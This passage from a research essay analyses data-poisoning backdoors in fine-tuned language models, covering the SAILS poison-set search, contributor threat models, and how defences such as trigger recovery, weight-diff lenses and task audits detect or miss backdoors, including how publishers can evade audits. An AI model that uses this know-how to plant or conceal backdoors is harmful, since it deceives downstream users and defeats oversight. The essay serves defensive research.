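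The most worrying case is a contributor who knows the base model and most of the data. This is plausible because developers often announce which open-weight model they started from, and many build on public instruction datasets. An employee or contractor may know the rest. The training settings are harder to guess, but an exact match may not be necessary. The SAILS scorer still found strong sets when Muhamed and colleagues moved it from quick training runs to full ones. However, they tested the last ten sets at full scale, a step that a contributor could only imitate.

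The Kimi-K2.5 attack shows that an attacker can rehearse without seeing a model's weights, but the attacker there was a customer who also chose all the clean data. Running the search on a guessed copy of a victim's training run, then testing the chosen set once on the real run, would give stronger evidence about contributors.

### Cheap writing and expensive searching

Writing poisoned data with AutoBackdoor and tuning a model on it costs cents, while searching for a strong set of poisoned data costs about a hundred dollars or more. People who claim that automation makes backdoors cheap often don't distinguish between the two.

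With the resources needed for one careful search, an attacker could instead make hundreds of backdoored models without checking whether any of them works well. An attacker who publishes models might prefer this, releasing them for different subjects under different names. It does little for an attacker who has a single chance to contribute ten training examples and would therefore prefer the search.

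More attempts help an attacker only if each has its own way of reaching a victim. A thousand poisoned datasets that nobody downloads do no harm, and a burst of similar uploads may attract attention and raise $d$. Writing the text was also easy before agents did it.

The search may require too much compute as models grow. Muhamed and colleagues expect that models with 70 billion parameters or more will need queries that use less compute or better estimates of attack success. They attacked a much larger model, Kimi-K2.5, with only 200 queries, but that search covered only sets of two examples.

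Lower skill requirements are a stronger argument for automation than lower costs. Someone who wants to choose a poison set by influence functions has to understand Hessians and gradient projections, or at least find code that handles them. Someone using SAILS only has to be able to run fine-tuning jobs and train a small text model. Muhamed and colleagues withheld finished poison sets and backdoored models, but they released a full implementation, so a search now takes competent engineering rather than research skill.

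Language models may lower it further. ITPro quotes Microsoft's statement that Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, "discovered most of this threat autonomously" while running the Opus 4.5 model. The threat is Lazarus, so the agent helped to find a new kind of attack, which is a larger contribution than writing data for a known one. In the statement, Microsoft does not say how much guidance the researchers gave, and professional researchers of model internals are better placed to direct such an agent than most criminals are.

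### What present defences detect

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data or in the tuned model. Muhamed and colleagues did not test their chosen sets against either kind of defence, and the four removal methods in the AutoBackdoor comparison left every backdoor usable. Three studies provide better evidence about detection, each examining the tuned model for a different sign of tampering.

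**Recovering the trigger.** *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as agreeing to harmful requests, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model. The defender also doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned the model.

The method that worked best for finding the trigger was simple. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. Three gradient-based search methods never found it. They found generic strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

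This result is weaker than it may sound because the researchers used information a real defender would lack. Their list always contained the trigger, and they inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million responses. If the trigger were an unknown pair of those tokens, there would be 576 million candidates to test. A topic trigger has no fixed string to search for.

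Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoored models became easy to manipulate with many unrelated strings. This is unusual enough to justify a closer look at a model, even if the trigger stays unknown.

A scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 does not need a ready-made list. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, extracts suspicious fragments, and checks whether they change the model's attention patterns and make its output less random. It needs the model files and works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, so it should detect a backdoor that triggers a stock refusal much better than one that triggers a slanted opinion.

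**Comparing the model before and after tuning.** If the original model is public, a defender can ask what fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method starts by subtracting the original weights from the tuned ones:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

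From this difference it extracts the few directions in which tuning changed each layer most. A direction $x$ in the middle of a network is not readable by itself, so the method multiplies it by a matrix $J_\ell$, which estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the model's final layer. It then converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{scores} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, x)\big),$$

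where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final state into predicted tokens. If someone has tuned a model to talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list.

The method placed a word that names the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to notice it among many lists of unrelated words. They present the score as a way to compare methods, not as a complete detector.

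They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were false. One technique ranked the trigger first or second among all tokens for some backdoors, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control. The technique had found a token the model learned to recognize, which is not necessarily one that makes it misbehave.

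Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a publisher who anticipates the audit can hide a backdoor from comparisons of outputs and activations, or from comparisons of weights. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion. Both kinds require control over training or the finished weights, which a contributor who only supplies data doesn't have, so model comparison looks more promising against contributors than against publishers.

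To detect Lazarus, Microsoft also recommends checking whether the changes to a model's weights are unusually concentrated, because Lazarus changes a few weight vectors a great deal while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. This test is unlikely to help with poisoned data, because a backdoor learned through fine-tuning will produce the broad pattern of change typical of ordinary fine-tuning. Kirkwood also points out that Microsoft gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for its suggestion that AI agents audit the weights.

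**Auditing task by task.** Some poisoned models misbehave on a whole task, such as writing poems, without any added trigger. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for this by querying the tuned model and the original, without access to either one's weights. They give both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and compare the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that the two models assign to each next token. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

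$$D(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. $D$ is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and reaches about 0.69 when no token is possible under both. For example, if the original model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10% and the tuned model reverses them, $D$ is about 0.37.

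Harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so a high value only marks a task for closer inspection. The audit takes the three tasks with the largest average divergence and collects answers from both models. It then looks for words or phrases that keep appearing in the tuned model's answers and never appear in the original's. If one of them occurs in at least 60% of the answers, the audit reports poisoning.

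Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models from two families, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They report that stronger attacks were detected more often and that clean models caused few false alarms. The 60% threshold is also the rate at which they count an attack as successful. A model that inserts the attacker's phrase in 40% of its poems would normally pass as clean, though many users would see the phrase.

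The audit also found the target subject in virtual prompt injection attacks. It would probably miss the date-phrase backdoor, because its prompts don't contain the phrase, so the tuned model would answer them normally.

In all three studies, the researchers built their main test models with standard recipes and did not search for strong poison sets. Sun and colleagues also included 12 models from adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, but this is a different test from searching for the strongest poison examples. It is therefore unknown whether such a search helps an attacker against these methods.

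Automation may not help an attacker much against these three defences, because they examine what the model has learned, regardless of which examples taught it. The trigger look-up worked wherever the backdoor was effective, and the task audit became more reliable as the attack became stronger. If a better poison set raises a backdoor's success from 20% to 80%, these defences may find it more easily. Automation would probably help more against inspection of the training data, because a stronger poison set can be smaller, and a reader is less likely to notice four poisoned examples than a hundred.

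Present defences are weak mainly because of what each one assumes. One works only if the trigger is on its list, another requires access to the original model, and a third works only if its prompts include the target task. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that a defence built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. A defender could combine several methods, but their false alarms would also add up.

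### Stating the attacker's search budget

Defenders can also use the same search. A company testing how vulnerable its fine-tuning process is will usually plant a backdoor with random examples and measure the success rate. For the quick date-phrase backdoor, that test would give an average of 4%, while SAILS found a set of the same size that reached 72%, a difference due entirely to the attacker's effort.

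Muhamed and colleagues conclude that a claim about vulnerability means little without the attacker's search budget. They compare this with attacks on deployed models, where success also rises as the attacker tries more prompts. A useful claim would be, "After 1,500 fine-tuning runs, the strongest set of four examples we found succeeded on 72% of triggered requests." It should also include the search method, because the best of 1,500 random sets reached only 39%.

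Such a figure is only a lower bound on the worst case. Even if 1,500 random sets all fail, about 0.2% of the 27 billion possible sets, or 54 million, could plausibly still succeed, and a better search might find one of them. A guided search that fails is more reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that no set would succeed.

The defender also has to guess the trigger and the target behaviour, whereas an attacker needs only one combination that works. A company can test for the behaviours that would damage it most, but it cannot test every topic and phrase.

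In other respects the defender has the easier task. A company can rehearse the attack on its own model, with its own data and training settings, which most contributors lack. A small test of the search costs a few hundred dollars, which is little compared with the cost of building a product on the tuned model. This is part of Muhamed and colleagues' case for releasing their code. They argue that fine-tuning services already accept untrusted data, and that a defence tested only against random poison has faced much weaker attacks than are possible.

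The model audits also need to be tested against searched poison sets. Searching for a strong poison set takes 76 GPU-hours per model, so covering all 800 of ToxScreen's models would take about 61,000 GPU-hours, which is too much for most research groups. Covering thirty models would take about 2,300 GPU-hours and would allow a first comparison between searched and random poison sets at equal attack success, showing whether the choice of examples affects detection.
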